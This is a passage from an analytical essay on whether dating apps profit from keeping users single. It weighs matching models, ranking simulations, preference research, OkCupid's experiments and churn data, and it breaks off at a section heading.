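Wittbrodt's model is more realistic in that couples can break up and return to the platform. But they break up at the same rate no matter how well they suit each other, so the platform can't gain repeat customers by making poor matches, which is the motive Antler and colleagues describe.

Gieselmann's assumptions about prices seem the better guide to dating apps as they are. Wittbrodt's model is more useful for judging how an app might behave if it sold better introductions directly. Such an app would have less reason to waste its users' time, but it might not serve some of them at all.

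### Popular users on a South Korean app

Neither model uses data from a dating app. *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms* (Celdir, Cho and Hwang, 2024) uses fifteen months of records from a large South Korean platform with 198,857 men and 39,939 women. Çeldir's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems* (2023), includes a detailed version of the study.

The platform sends each user two cards a day, each with a photograph and a few facts about someone of the other sex. The user can open a card to see the full profile and then send a message. If the other person accepts the message, the two can chat, so an accepted message is a match on this platform. Users pay to open cards and to send messages, but accepting a message is free.

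Few cards led to a match. Men opened 30% of theirs and wrote to 8% of the women whose cards they opened, and the women accepted 9% of those messages. Women opened 8% of their cards and wrote to 2% of the men whose cards they opened, but the men accepted 41% of the messages. Together, these rates imply about 42,500 matches from 22 million cards, or one match for every 530 cards.

The platform recommended popular people more often, even though they were harder to match with. Users rate each other's attractiveness from 1 to 5, and each extra point in a person's average rating was associated with 64% more recommendations, after controlling for sex, age, religion and several other characteristics. Women with above-average ratings accepted 8% of the messages they received, compared with 13% for other women. Among men, the figures were 39% and 45%.

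Celdir and colleagues use a three-stage model to explain why a platform might do this. First, the platform chooses how many of the women it recommends to men are popular. Next, users decide whether to pay to send a message, based on how much they like the person, how likely that person is to accept, and what they could find elsewhere. The platform earns money at this stage, before any match happens. Finally, matches form when recipients accept messages, and recipients become choosier as their inboxes fill up.

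In this model, a platform that maximizes its income favours popular women if

α < 2 / (2q + 1)

Here q is the extra value that a popular woman offers on average, and α measures how much choosier popular women are because they have better options elsewhere. Both lie between 0 and 1. If q is below 0.5, the right-hand side is more than 1, so the condition always holds. If q is 1, the condition fails once α exceeds two-thirds, because popular women are then so hard to match with that men would rather write to someone else.

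A platform that maximizes matches also needs people to send messages, so it too often favours popular women. But unlike the other platform, it does worse when messages go unanswered. In the researchers' numerical experiments, it recommended popular women less often than the other platform did, and the gap widened as these women became choosier.

### How far income and matches diverge

The researchers then trained a model on the platform's records to predict whether a user would open another's card, write to them or accept their message. They used its predictions to simulate fifteen months under three rankings. The first showed the cards most likely to lead to a paid message, the second showed those most likely to lead to an accepted message, and the third showed cards at random, to give popular and unpopular users equal exposure. The table adds together the results for men and women.

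| Ranking | Cards opened | Messages sent | Matches | Popular share of women shown | Popular share of men shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes income | 2,967,000 | 661,000 | 126,000 | 69% | 68% |
| Maximizes matches | 2,890,000 | 551,000 | 157,000 | 52% | 66% |
| Random | 2,422,000 | 279,000 | 52,000 | 45% | 43% |

Celdir and colleagues conclude that maximizing income and maximizing matches are "not necessarily at odds", and the random ranking does much worse on both. But switching from the income-maximizing ranking to the match-maximizing one produces 25% more matches, with 3% fewer opened cards and 17% fewer messages. The platform charges for opened cards and messages, so the switch would cost it between 3% and 17% of its income, depending on the prices. A company might reasonably accept a loss close to 3% for the sake of its reputation, but 17% would be hard to explain to shareholders.

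Nearly all of the conflict comes from which women the platform shows to men. There, the ranking that maximizes matches produces 38% more matches from 19% fewer messages. For the men it shows to women, the two rankings are almost identical. Çeldir estimates that popular women are 70% more selective than other women, while popular men are only 19% more selective than other men. Men therefore pay to send many messages that popular women turn down.

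The poor results of the random ranking are weaker evidence against equal exposure than they seem. A random ranking uses nothing the platform knows about people's tastes, and that alone would lead to far fewer matches. When the platform shows women to men, the ranking that maximizes matches comes fairly close to equal exposure, with popular women making up 52% of those shown and 45% of the population. It still produces three times as many matches as the random ranking. A fairer test would use a ranking that selects the best cards for each user while giving popular and unpopular people equal exposure overall.

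A larger problem is that the study counts accepted messages and has no data on whether the two people met, liked each other or became a couple, so the ranking with the most matches might not produce the most relationships. The simulation also doesn't seem to have anyone leave the platform after a successful match. Its totals imply roughly 4,400 people on each side, averaging about 30 matches each over the fifteen months, while the average user on the real platform had fewer than one. If people can match 30 times and keep paying, a platform can easily raise its income and its matches together. Critics of dating apps worry about matches that lead both people to stop paying, and these results can't show whether a platform would have an incentive to produce them.

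### How much word of mouth a platform needs

Çeldir also has a simpler model with two periods, in which people who match in the first period leave. Newcomers arrive in the second period, and more of them come if the platform made more matches in the first. If the platform starts with N men and a share M of them find a match, the number of men in the second period is

N × (1 − M) + N × η × M = N × (1 + (η − 1) × M)

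The symbol η stands for the number of new men who join for each man who leaves with a partner. Women join in equal numbers. If η is 1, each couple attracts just enough people to replace itself. Good matching shrinks the platform if η is below 1 and makes it grow if η is above 1.

When η is zero, the most profitable recommendations are those that maximize immediate income. As η rises towards 10, they increasingly resemble those that maximize matches. In the model, every match counts as a departure, which is unrealistic when a match is only an accepted message, but the same reasoning applies to lasting pairings.

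Reputation should therefore matter most to young platforms. Carnegie Mellon University's *Popularity Matters More than Compatibility on Dating Apps* (2023), a summary of the research, suggests that a new platform may favour popular users less, since a high match rate helps it attract people, and may give income more priority as it matures. A little-known app might gain several users from every couple it brings together, while Tinder probably gains fewer because so many online daters have already tried it. Çeldir didn't estimate η from the South Korean records, but a company could get a rough figure for its own app by asking new users whether a couple who met there had recommended it.

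## The view that the trouble lies in measurement and prediction

On a third view, dating companies mostly don't know which introductions are good. Critics assume the companies know and hold good introductions back, while defenders assume they know and profit from making them. On this third view, companies set their algorithms to maximize what they can count, users' clicks are a poor guide to what users want, and nobody can predict from two profiles whether two people will suit each other. If so, a company run entirely for its users' benefit would have much of the same trouble.

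### Likes and messages are what companies can count

Engineers can only train an algorithm on recorded outcomes. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) used the likes and replies of 200 men and 200 women on a Japanese dating platform to estimate how much each person would like each of the others, then compared several rankings by the expected number of matches. The study aimed to distribute matches more fairly, a goal unrelated to prolonging subscriptions, but it still treated matches as the benefit to be distributed.

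This would do little harm if more interest at the start reliably led to more relationships. Otani (2026) was able to check this in *Happy Birthday?* with records from IBJ, a Japanese marriage agency with an online platform. An IBJ member who likes a profile applies for a formal meeting. If the meeting goes well, the two start dating, at first non-exclusively. Unlike most platforms, IBJ records each further step up to an accepted proposal.

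Profiles on IBJ show age in years, so on a member's birthday the displayed age goes up by one while the other verified details stay the same. Otani compared the same members just before and after their birthdays. The number of applications they received changed little and usually rose. But among women aged 31 to 40, the number of applications that eventually led to an engagement fell at nine of the ten ages, including by about 22% at age 35. More of the applications came from older men, whose applications were less likely to lead anywhere, and about 17% fewer meetings took place per application. A company that counted only applications would have concluded that these women were doing slightly better.

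An application on IBJ is a request to meet, which is a much more serious step than a swipe. Likes on an ordinary app may well predict relationships less accurately than applications do.

### When more browsing means less value

A company might try to serve its users by giving them more of whatever they spend time on. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can go wrong even if the company cares only about its users' wellbeing. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away.

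Their model is about people scrolling through posts or videos, but the items could also be profiles on a dating app. Each user has two selves. The reflective self knows what the user really wants from a visit, and the impulsive self only reacts to the item on the screen. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay.

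Suppose that each profile is worth v to Mia while she is still interested, and that she gives up W by not doing something else with the time. After each profile, there is a chance q that she still has something to gain from another. There is also a chance p that the profile appeals to her impulsive self. Then

profiles viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

value to Mia = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

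The first term in each line covers the profiles she wants to see. The second covers those she sees after she has had enough, which take up her time without benefiting her. If the total value would be negative, her reflective self doesn't open the app.

With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, she wants to see five profiles on average. The table shows what happens as the company makes the profiles harder to stop looking at.

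| Chance that impulse takes over (p) | Profiles viewed per visit | Value to Mia |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.75, Mia looks at 60% more profiles and gets 60% less value from them. If the company had instead found profiles that held her real interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 0.875 and leaving p at zero, she would also have viewed eight profiles, and her value would have risen to 8. The company sees eight profiles per visit in both cases, so it can't tell from the length of her visits whether it has helped her.

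Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can only change p, the setting that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no value. Beyond that point, the user quits abruptly. In the company's records, Mia's visits would get longer until she stopped visiting, and her inactive account would look the same as if she had left with Tom.

Making an app more gripping can help its users. Suppose that clearer photographs raise both p and the value of each profile, so that v climbs from 2 towards 2.8 as p climbs from 0 towards 1. Mia then gains from longer visits until p reaches 0.5, where her value peaks at 6. But a company that maximized the length of her visits would push p to about 0.9, and she would look at between 13 and 14 profiles and get nothing from them.

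Changing who runs the algorithm wouldn't solve this. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a browser plug-in that re-ranks a platform's content on the user's behalf. If the plug-in's makers can see only what the user clicks on, they will make the same mistake as the platform.

The model fits browsing better than it fits the search for a partner. One excellent introduction can be worth more than a thousand pleasant evenings of swiping, but the model can't account for that because it gives every profile the same expected value. It also treats the reflective self's wishes as the real ones. That seems right for someone who wants a relationship and regrets the hours spent swiping, but one in five people in the SSRS survey mainly wanted something fun or interesting to do. Real users would also reach their limits at different times, so a company that pushed too hard would lose some of them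 at every step and might stop well short of the worst outcome.

### What daters say they want and whom they like

If clicks are misleading, a company could rely on what users say they want. Many apps ask for a preferred age range, and some ask about much more. Several large studies have compared such answers with how people react to real partners.

In *No gender differences in attraction to young partners*, Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues (2025) studied 4,500 blind dates arranged by Tawkify, a matchmaking company whose clients wanted a long-term partner. Most of the daters had given an upper age limit. According to a summary by UC Davis, where Eastwick works, these limits did not affect the daters' choices. Women generally say they prefer older partners, but after the dates both sexes were slightly more attracted to younger ones.

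Age limits strongly affect who gets seen, though. Otani found that the pool of active members on IBJ was about a third larger than the pool whose stated age range included a given person, so the filters removed about a quarter of that person's possible suitors. If the limits mean as little on IBJ as they did on the blind dates, many of these exclusions benefit nobody, even though the company is only doing what its users asked.

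A much larger study covers other traits. Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, asked 10,358 people in 43 countries to rate how much they wanted each of 35 traits in an ideal partner. The participants then rated a real partner or potential partner on the same traits and described their romantic feelings for that person. The researchers used the first set of answers to rank the traits by stated preference. They made a second ranking according to how strongly each trait predicted the participants' feelings, which psychologists call a revealed preference. (On a dating app, the term refers to what people's clicks, likes and payments suggest they want.)

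| Trait | Rank by what people said | Rank by what predicted their feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 1 | 2 |
| A good listener | 5 | 14 |
| Patient | 10 | 18 |
| A good lover | 12 | 1 |
| Smells good | 15 | 4 |
| Sexy | 19 | 6 |

The two rankings agreed fairly well overall, but people, especially women, underestimated how much physical attraction mattered to them. Women also rated earning potential as more important than men did, but it predicted both sexes' feelings about equally well.

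Some of these differences may come from the method. Participants rated both the person's traits and their own feelings, and someone in love may well give their partner a high rating for smell.

The more important question for a dating company is whether Mia would be happier with someone who fits her own list than with someone most people would like. Eastwick and colleagues found that a rise of one standard deviation in how well a partner fitted the participant's own ideals went with a rise of only 0.11 standard deviations in romantic feeling, compared with 0.34 for fit with the average person's ideals. A detailed questionnaire can therefore help a little, but a company could get more from knowing who is generally appealing.

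Research on the Australian dating site RSVP supports the same conclusion. Stephen Whyte and Benno Torgler of Queensland University of Technology analysed 219,013 contacts made by 41,936 members over four months in 2016, as Medical Xpress (2017) reported. Most daters contacted people who bore no resemblance to their stated wish list, according to PsyPost's *Online daters ignore wish list when choosing a match* (2017). This evidence is weaker than that from the blind dates, because sending a message takes little effort and a wish list may describe an ideal that few people on the site could meet.

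Ben Karney, a psychologist at UCLA, told WHYY's *Dating apps have a 'gold mine' of data on attraction* that people say they want to watch documentaries but watch *The Bachelor*. Under the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, watching a programme doesn't prove that somebody wants to spend their evenings that way, so this gap isn't enough reason for companies to ignore what users say and go by what they do.

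People's behaviour on a screen can also differ from their behaviour on a date. OkCupid, a dating site that Match Group owns, once ran an app for blind dates. *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (2014), a blog post by OkCupid co-founder Christian Rudder, reports that women who used the app enjoyed their dates more or less regardless of how good-looking the man was. On the main site, the same women were as choosy about looks as everyone else. An algorithm trained on their clicks would have learned to show them handsome men, which would have done little to make their dates more enjoyable.

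These studies show that people are bad at describing the kind of partner they want, but none shows that people are wrong about wanting a relationship. A user who breaks her own age limit may still be looking for a husband, so a company can't use this research to argue that people who swipe every night must prefer swiping to a relationship.

### Predicting who will suit whom

A company that knew exactly what Mia wanted would still need to find a man she would like who would also like her. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017), in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, tested whether machine learning could do this for two groups of university students, 350 in all, at speed-dating events. The students spent half an hour on a questionnaire about their personalities, values and ideal partners, which yielded 182 measures for the first group and 112 for the second. A week or two later, each student went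 on about twelve four-minute dates and rated how much they desired each person.

The researchers split each rating into parts. Suppose the average rating across all dates is 5. Mia is choosy and gives her dates 4 on average, while Tom is popular and receives 7 on average. These averages predict that Mia will give Tom a 6 (5 − 1 + 2). If she gives him an 8, the other two points are her unique desire for him. Dating companies that promise a personal match are promising to predict this unique desire, which accounted for the largest share of the differences in the students' ratings.

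Joel and colleagues used random forests, which combine thousands of decision trees and can find combinations of traits that researchers didn't specify in advance. They also trained models on the first group and tested them on the second.

| What the models predicted | Share of variation explained | Correlation with actual ratings in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| How much someone desires others in general | 5% to 18% | 0.19 |
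| How much others desire someone in general | 18% to 27% | 0.26 |
| A man's unique desire for a woman | −5% to 0% | −0.06 |
| A woman's unique desire for a man | −3% to 1% | 0.02 |

A negative figure means that the model did worse than guessing the average for every pair. The questionnaires therefore helped somewhat in predicting who was choosy and who was popular, but barely helped in predicting who would particularly like whom.

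The method seems to have been sound. The researchers also built models that used the students' impressions from just after each date instead of the questionnaires. These models explained 17% to 29% of unique desire, and the best predictor was how much chemistry the students had felt. Feeling chemistry with someone is close to desiring them, so this result doesn't help a matchmaker, but it shows that the models could find a pattern when one existed.

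Joel and colleagues note several limits on the result. The students were nearly all about 20 and attended the same university, so they probably differed less in background than the users of an app, where age, religion and education might predict a good deal. Unique desire could also depend on many tiny effects that would only show up with thousands of participants. And the study measured attraction after four minutes, not happiness in a relationship. They knew of no study that had measured people before they met and followed them until they became an established couple. Eastwick, Joel and colleagues studied part of that period in *Predicting Romantic Interest during Early Relationship Development* (2021), which tracked 208 single people's interest in 1,065 potential partners over seven months.

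More recently, Shang, Yan and Liu (2025), in *Love First, Know Later*, had a language model act out a conversation between two speed-daters, based on what was known about each, and then rate how well they got on. They tested these ratings against real speed-dating results using the usual measure, the chance that a method ranks a pair who matched above a pair who didn't. Guessing would score 0.50. With only the information available before the date, the simulated dates scored 0.60, and logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored 0.61.

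Both scores may also partly reflect popularity, since two popular people are more likely to match whether or not they suit each other. Two such different methods got almost the same score, which suggests that the problem was how little information the profiles contained, though stronger language models might do better.

Shang and colleagues did much better at predicting divorce, scoring 0.92, although logistic regression scored a perfect 1.00. That test used answers from people who had already married, and a dating app has no comparable answers for two strangers.

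People who have worked for dating companies tend to agree that compatibility is hard to predict. Helen Fisher, an anthropologist whose research Match Group funded, told WHYY that dating sites are really "introducing sites". Jess Carbino, a former sociologist at Tinder and Bumble, came to think that attraction depends on people's childhoods, past relationships and stage of life, which apps can't measure. This view suits the industry, because a company can't be blamed for hiding a partner it couldn't have identified. But Joel and colleagues, who weren't selling subscriptions, couldn't predict unique desire either.

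### OkCupid's false compatibility scores

OkCupid gave each pair of users a "match percentage", a compatibility score based on their answers to its questions. Pairs with higher scores had longer conversations and were more likely to exchange contact details, which seemed to show that the score worked. But users could see the score, and the company began to wonder whether these pairs got on because OkCupid had told them they would.

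Rudder described a test of this in the same 2014 post. OkCupid told pairs whose true score was 30% that it was 90%. They sent each other more first messages and were also more likely to exchange four messages, which OkCupid counted as a real conversation.

The company then ran a fuller test, as The Society Pages (2014) explained. It showed pairs with true match scores of 30%, 60% and 90% a random score that was wrong two-thirds of the time. Refinery29's *OkCupid Has Been Messing With Your Mind* (2014) reported from Rudder's chart that badly matched pairs who thought they were well matched had a 17% chance of a conversation, and well-matched pairs who thought they were badly matched had a 16% chance. Pairs who had a high score and knew it did best. Rudder concluded that if users could have only a good match or the belief in one, "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth".

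A difference of one percentage point means little without the number of pairs, which the text of the post leaves out. The broader and more useful result is that the true score and the displayed score each made a difference. The true score therefore contained some information about who would get on, but some of the displayed score's apparent accuracy came from suggestion. A company that shows users its predictions and then checks them against what the users do will overestimate their accuracy.

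Four messages may also be a poor test of whether people like each other. One reader objected in the comments that she had kept talking to men who bored her because their match scores were above 90% and she hoped things would improve. On her account, the false scores only made people talk for longer. OkCupid had no data on whether any of these pairs became couples, so it couldn't tell whether the scores had also changed how people felt about each other.

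Many users were angry, partly because people might have passed over a good match after being told it was a bad one. In an interview, *It's Not OK Cupid*, Rudder said that OkCupid later gave the correct score to every user who had sent a message during the test.

Another OkCupid experiment shows that activity and useful contact can move in opposite directions. On January 15, 2013, the site hid all its photographs for seven hours. Activity fell sharply, a failure by the usual measures, but people answered first messages 44% more often than usual and exchanged contact details sooner, according to The Week's *OkCupid*. Those who stayed on a site without photographs were probably unusual, and they still cared about looks. When the photographs came back, 2,200 people were in conversations that had started without photographs, and those conversations faded.

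### What a company can do without knowing who suits whom

A company can slow Mia's search without identifying her ideal partner. In Gieselmann's model, it only has to know who is popular, so that it can introduce people to others who will turn them down. Joel and colleagues found that popularity was the easiest thing to predict, and a dating app barely needs to predict it because it can count likes. *It takes two to tango* reviews earlier research that found a clear hierarchy, in which some users receive many likes and others find few matches or none.

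A company also doesn't need a theory of compatibility to limit how many people see a profile, or to sell boosts and roses. Poor prediction may even make these sales easier, because customers who can't tell how well an app finds partners can't judge whether a boost was worth buying.

Poor measurement also doesn't explain what companies do with the things they can measure. In Celdir and colleagues' simulation of the South Korean app, the ranking that maximized matches produced 25% more of them than the ranking that maximized income, and both used the same predictions. A company that chose the income ranking would be giving up matches it knew how to make.

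Companies also decide, in part, what they measure. IBJ knows which of its members get engaged because counsellors follow each couple and its contract requires members to report engagements. A member who leaves without reporting one and then marries someone they met there faces sanctions. IBJ also charges substantial fees and checks members' documents. Few people would accept these terms from an app that costs $20 a month, but an app could still collect more than a count of likes by asking users whether they had met and whether they wanted to meet again. Match Group made such a decision when it chose Sparks as a proxy for connection, since a count of conversations costs less to collect than reports of dates.

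In the model by Antler and colleagues, a company has no reason to learn more about who suits whom, because better-suited couples come back less often. So some of the industry's ignorance could come from how it earns money. Outsiders can't easily find out how much, because they lack the data to test what a serious effort would achieve. Karney told WHYY that he had tried to persuade dating companies to share their data and had so far failed.

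The third view is strongest on compatibility, which researchers with no financial interest in bad matches have found very hard to predict. Even an app that charged nothing would therefore introduce people to many others who didn't suit them. The view explains much less about paid visibility, limits on free likes, or a company's choice of a convenient proxy when a better one is available.

### Questions that divide the three views

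The three views lead to different expectations about four things that researchers, regulators and the companies themselves can observe.

| | Platforms profit when users stay single | Good matching is good business | The trouble is measurement and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do users leave? | Many give up after a long search | Many find a partner and recommend the app | For both reasons, and the company can't easily tell which |
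| What do the algorithms maximize? | Income or time on the app, even at the cost of matches | The best available proxy for a relationship | Likes, matches and messages, because they are easy to count |
| What have outsiders found? | Features that delay matches and raise income | Companies giving up short-term income for better matches | Mistakes that don't consistently favour the company |
| Do payment terms change what companies do? | Yes, a company paid for results would match people better | Not much, because good matching already pays | Not much, unless the company can also measure results |

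The last question comes closest to separating the effect of financial incentives from the effect of not knowing which users become couples. Suppose a matchmaker earned more from couples than from single people. If it still ranked profiles by likes and messages, the subscription model would be a poor explanation for why other apps do the same. If it began to find out which of its users became couples, companies that don't would find it harder to argue that this can't be known.

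## Why people leave dating apps

A subscriber who cancels may have found a partner or given up, and the company loses the payments either way. Better matching should lead more people to leave with a partner and fewer to leave discouraged, so its effect on the company's income depends on which change is larger.

Better matching leads more users to leave because they found a partner and fewer to leave because they got discouraged. Platforms profit from users staying single only if the first effect is larger. Good matching is good business only if the second is larger, or if the couples bring in enough new subscribers to cover the loss. If the trouble lies in measurement, companies know how many people left but not why, so they can't tell which of these cases describes their own app.

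### Two ways to leave

Suppose that each month a share s of subscribers leave with a partner and a share d leave discouraged, and that these rates are the same however long someone has subscribed. Then

expected paying months = 1 / (s + d)

and a share s / (s + d) of subscribers eventually leave with a partner. The table gives two invented cases in which a company improves its matching.

| Invented case | Success exits per month | Discouraged exits per month | Expected paying months | Share who leave with a partner |
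|---|---|---|---|---|
| App A, before | 2% | 10% | 8.3 | 17% |
| App A, after | 3% | 7% | 10 | 30% |
| App B, before | 5% | 5% | 10 | 50% |
| App B, after | 8% | 4% | 8.3 | 67% |

Users do better in both cases, but at Hinge's average of about $32 a month, App A gains $53 per subscriber from the change and App B loses $53. The company gains whenever discouraged exits fall by more percentage points than success exits rise. An app where most people give up has more discouraged users to keep, so improving it is more likely to make money than improving an app that already works well.

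Subscription length is a poor guide to how well an app serves its users. After the improvement on App A, people who find a partner take 10 months on average to do so, up from 8.3, even though their monthly chance of finding one has risen by half. The average rose because fewer people give up partway through a long search.

Word of mouth changes the calculation. If each success exit brings in r new subscribers who behave like the old ones, then the expected paying months, including those of the recruits and everyone they bring in later, are

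1 / (d + (1 − r) × s)

Each success exit is then a net loss of only 1 − r subscribers. App B breaks even when r is two-thirds, meaning that every three people who leave with a partner bring in two more subscribers. Couples who break up and resubscribe also count towards r.

So the direction of the incentive can differ between apps and change as an app improves. Determining it for a real app would require both exit rates, measured before and after a change in matching.

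### Matches and staying on a Japanese platform

Ren Kishimoto of the Institute of Science Tokyo and six colleagues studied part of this question in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, using data on users of a large Japanese dating platform who logged in during February 2025. They counted each person's matches that month and checked who logged in again in March. Among both women and men, users with few matches were much more likely to have left. Retention rose most steeply over the first few matches and more slowly after that. The researchers report each group's retention only relative to the group with the fewest matches, so the share of people who left isn't clear.

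A match may well give someone a reason to stay, but users who match more could also stay longer for other reasons. Someone who opened the app every day in February had more chances to match than someone who opened it once, and was also more likely to open it in March. To separate these explanations, the platform would have to give randomly chosen users more matches and see whether they stayed longer than other users.

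Login data also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of exit. A man who has found a girlfriend but still opens the app out of habit counts as retained.

Taken at face value, the platform looks more like App A than App B. More matches were associated with fewer exits in total, even though some of those matches presumably led to relationships. But a month may be too short to show the full effect. If Mia matches with Tom in February, becomes his girlfriend in April and then deletes the app, the data will show only that a match in February kept her active in March. A longer study might find that matches delay people's departure at first and cause it later. Having more matches also doesn't necessarily mean having better ones.

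### Ranking people by how likely they are to stay

Kishimoto and colleagues then designed an algorithm, called MRet, whose objective is retention. It first uses past records to estimate how each user's chance of staying depends on the number of matches they have had. For each possible introduction, it then adds up the expected gain for both people:

score = rise in her chance of staying + rise in his chance of staying

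Here is an example with invented numbers. Mia has had one match, and a second would raise her chance of staying from 75% to 80%. The app can show her Ben or Leo. Ben already has ten matches, and another would not change his chance of staying. Leo has none, and his first would raise his chance of staying from 60% to 75%. Mia has a 12% chance of matching with Ben and an 8% chance of matching with Leo.

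Ben: 0.12 × (5 + 0) = 0.6 percentage points

Leo: 0.08 × (5 + 15) = 1.6 percentage points

An algorithm that maximized matches would show her Ben first, while MRet would show her Leo.

Finding the best complete list of recommendations would take too much computing on a large platform, so MRet scores each candidate separately and ranks them by score. This shortcut relies on the assumption that each extra match adds less to a person's chance of staying than the one before. In a test with 20 people on each side, the shortcut did almost exactly as well as checking every possible list.

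The researchers compared MRet with other rankings in a simulation with 1,000 users on each side. Maximizing matches produced by far the most matches but kept about as many users as showing people at random, because so many of the matches went to people who already had plenty. MRet kept the most users, with only about 70% as many matches as the match-maximizing ranking. A ranking designed to be fair, which gave people exposure in proportion to how likely others were to match with them, kept fewer users than MRet. It did not consider how many matches each person needed to stay.

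A second simulation used records from the Japanese platform. The researchers chose 1,000 men and 1,000 women who had been relatively active, estimated the chance of a match for pairs who had never interacted, and took the retention curves from 60,000 other records. MRet again kept the most users. Maximizing matches also worked fairly well this time, because matches were so rare that the fair and random rankings produced too few. As in Celdir and colleagues' simulation of the South Korean app, no real user saw the rankings, so the study doesn't establish that MRet would keep more people on a live platform.

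MRet would probably help many users, because it gives matches to people who have had none and are otherwise the most likely to leave disappointed. But its objective treats every exit as a loss. In the simulation with invented users, more matches always made people more likely to stay, so nobody left because a match had worked out. The real records must include some people who left for that reason, and an algorithm that learns from those records will count their departures as failures.

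This does limited harm while the algorithm only counts matches and can't predict which of them will become relationships. If it could, maximizing retention could mean ranking the man Mia was most likely to marry below one who would keep her chatting for months. In the formula, maximizing retention means minimizing s + d, so equal reductions in s and d raise retention equally.

Kishimoto and colleagues consider retention "the ultimate goal for the majority of platforms", particularly those that depend on subscriptions, although Tinder has abandoned a retention target. They also point out that men are often the ones who pay for online dating, so a company might want to give men's retention more weight. Adjusting the algorithm this way could keep more men but lose more women, at least until the men noticed that there were fewer women to meet.

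### What former users report

Half of the dating app users in the SSRS survey had found a committed relationship that way, but this doesn't mean that half of all exits are due to success, because many people join more than once. If everyone made three separate attempts, each with about a 21% chance of success, half of them would succeed at least once.

SSRS also asked how apps had affected people's dating and relationships overall. A third said the effect had been mostly positive, 20% said mostly negative, and 47% said neither. More people reported a relationship than a positive effect, so some of those relationships presumably didn't last or didn't make up for the rest of the experience.

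European figures are lower. In a 2025 Galaxus survey, the share of respondents who said online dating had led to a committed relationship ranged from 19% to 33% across Switzerland, Germany, Austria, France and Italy (The Brussels Times, *Are dating apps making it harder to choose a partner?*, 2026).

Surveys that ask directly why people deleted an app are weaker evidence. In *Hinge*, a report by the survey-panel company The Panel Station, 49.6% of users who had deleted Hinge said they had found someone, 36% cited privacy or safety and 16.8% said they hadn't found matches. These answers add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently give several reasons, and the 49.6% isn't the share who left only because they had a partner. According to The Panel Station's *Unhinged Facts About Hinge*, 42% of the respondents were 50 or older, which is odd for an app whose users are mostly much younger.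 Older respondents have also had more time to find someone.

Morning Consult surveyed 2,207 US adults, 1,035 of whom had used dating apps, for *Women Are Falling Out of Love With Dating Apps* (2024). Women were among the groups most likely to have deleted an app. Besides finding a partner, their main reasons included safety concerns, not enjoying the app and not connecting with anyone.

These answers complicate the formula because better matching can't prevent every discouraged exit. A woman who leaves because strangers send her threatening messages needs better moderation or identity checks. If many discouraged exits are like this, improving the ranking will lower d by less than a company might hope. The company could still raise income by making the app safer, even if the app produced no more couples.

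Many people also leave too soon to have found a partner. *10 Dating App Churn Rate Statistics*, a compilation on a dating advice site, reports that only 26% of people who installed a dating app in 2025 were still using it a day later, and only 12% after a week. Most of those who left had probably never paid, so these figures are weak evidence about subscribers. But they show that the chance of leaving is much higher at the start, whereas the formula assumes constant rates.

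Payment records show who stopped paying for an app, but not why. YipitData's *90% Of Lapsed Tinder Payers Leave The Category* (2026) used emailed receipts to follow 6,089 Americans who had paid for Tinder between July 2024 and June 2025 and then stopped. Over the next year, 90.3% paid for no competing dating app, while 7.1% paid for Bumble and 2.9% for Grindr. YipitData treats this as a sign of disengagement, but the receipts can't distinguish people who lost interest from those who got married or kept using Tinder for free. Hinge, Tinder's sister app, isn't among the listed destinations, so people who switched to it may also count as having left.

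People who delete a dating app often reinstall it. A survey by the matchmaking firm Tawkify found that users delete and re-download dating apps six times a year on average, according to VICE's *Dating Apps Are Failing at the One Thing They Promised*. Tawkify competes with the apps, so it has an interest in making them look bad, but Hinge also writes about dating burnout and says it wants to avoid keeping people in a "delete-reinstall cycle". A company that counted each deletion as a permanent exit would overestimate both how many people gave up and how many found a partner.

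On this evidence, people commonly leave dating apps because they have found a partner. I wouldn't estimate what share of all exits this explains, because none of these surveys tracked new subscribers until they left and recorded their reasons.

### How a company could tell the exits apart

Customers who leave a dating service because it worked can be studied separately from those who leave for other reasons. Dechant, Spann and Becker (2019) did this in *Positive Customer Churn* by combining usage records with survey answers from 1,369 customers of an online dating service. Churn is the business term for customers leaving, and "positive churn" means that they leave because the service has worked. The researchers note that weight-loss programmes and health care also lose satisfied customers this way.

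Rimtailing (2020), a blog that summarized the study, reports that customers who sent many more messages than they received were less likely to leave with a partner and more likely to leave dissatisfied. Customers who received many more than they sent showed no difference in either outcome. If these patterns hold elsewhere, a company could use message counts it already has to estimate which way a user will leave. The blog concludes that services should encourage customers to send many messages, but this seems wrong unless the extra messages get replies, because unanswered messages would widen the imbalance linked to worse outcomes.

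A simpler method is to ask people why they left. Hinge's *You might get a survey from us* explains that the company surveys people who no longer use the app. Their answers could help Hinge estimate both exit rates, although couples may be more willing to respond than people who left angry.

*Hinge's "good churn" connects 50,000 dates a week*, a post by the analytics company Mixpanel that draws on the views of Hinge's data lead, gives a hypothetical example of why this matters. An app loses 20% of its users in a month, but 70% of those who left have started dating someone they met on it, so s is 14% and d is only 6%. A manager who saw only the 20% might conclude that the app was failing and change something that was working.

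Even if the company knew the two rates, it would still have to decide how to use them. On App B, a manager with perfect data would learn that better matching cost the company money. Match Group seems to expect a short-term loss and a long-term gain. In its annual report, the company says that users' success attracts newcomers through word of mouth, and that good outcomes also lead to "repeat usage". In 2025, it began to emphasize user outcomes more, especially for women. It warns investors that some of the new features have reduced revenue and user numbers in the short term and may do so again.

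This policy is costly for a company that only wanted to keep people single, but the report doesn't attribute the losses to people finding partners. Match Group has also been removing Tinder accounts that people don't use for dating and requiring some users to verify their profiles. Both measures reduce the number of users even if no one finds a partner.

### Marriage and divorce in US counties

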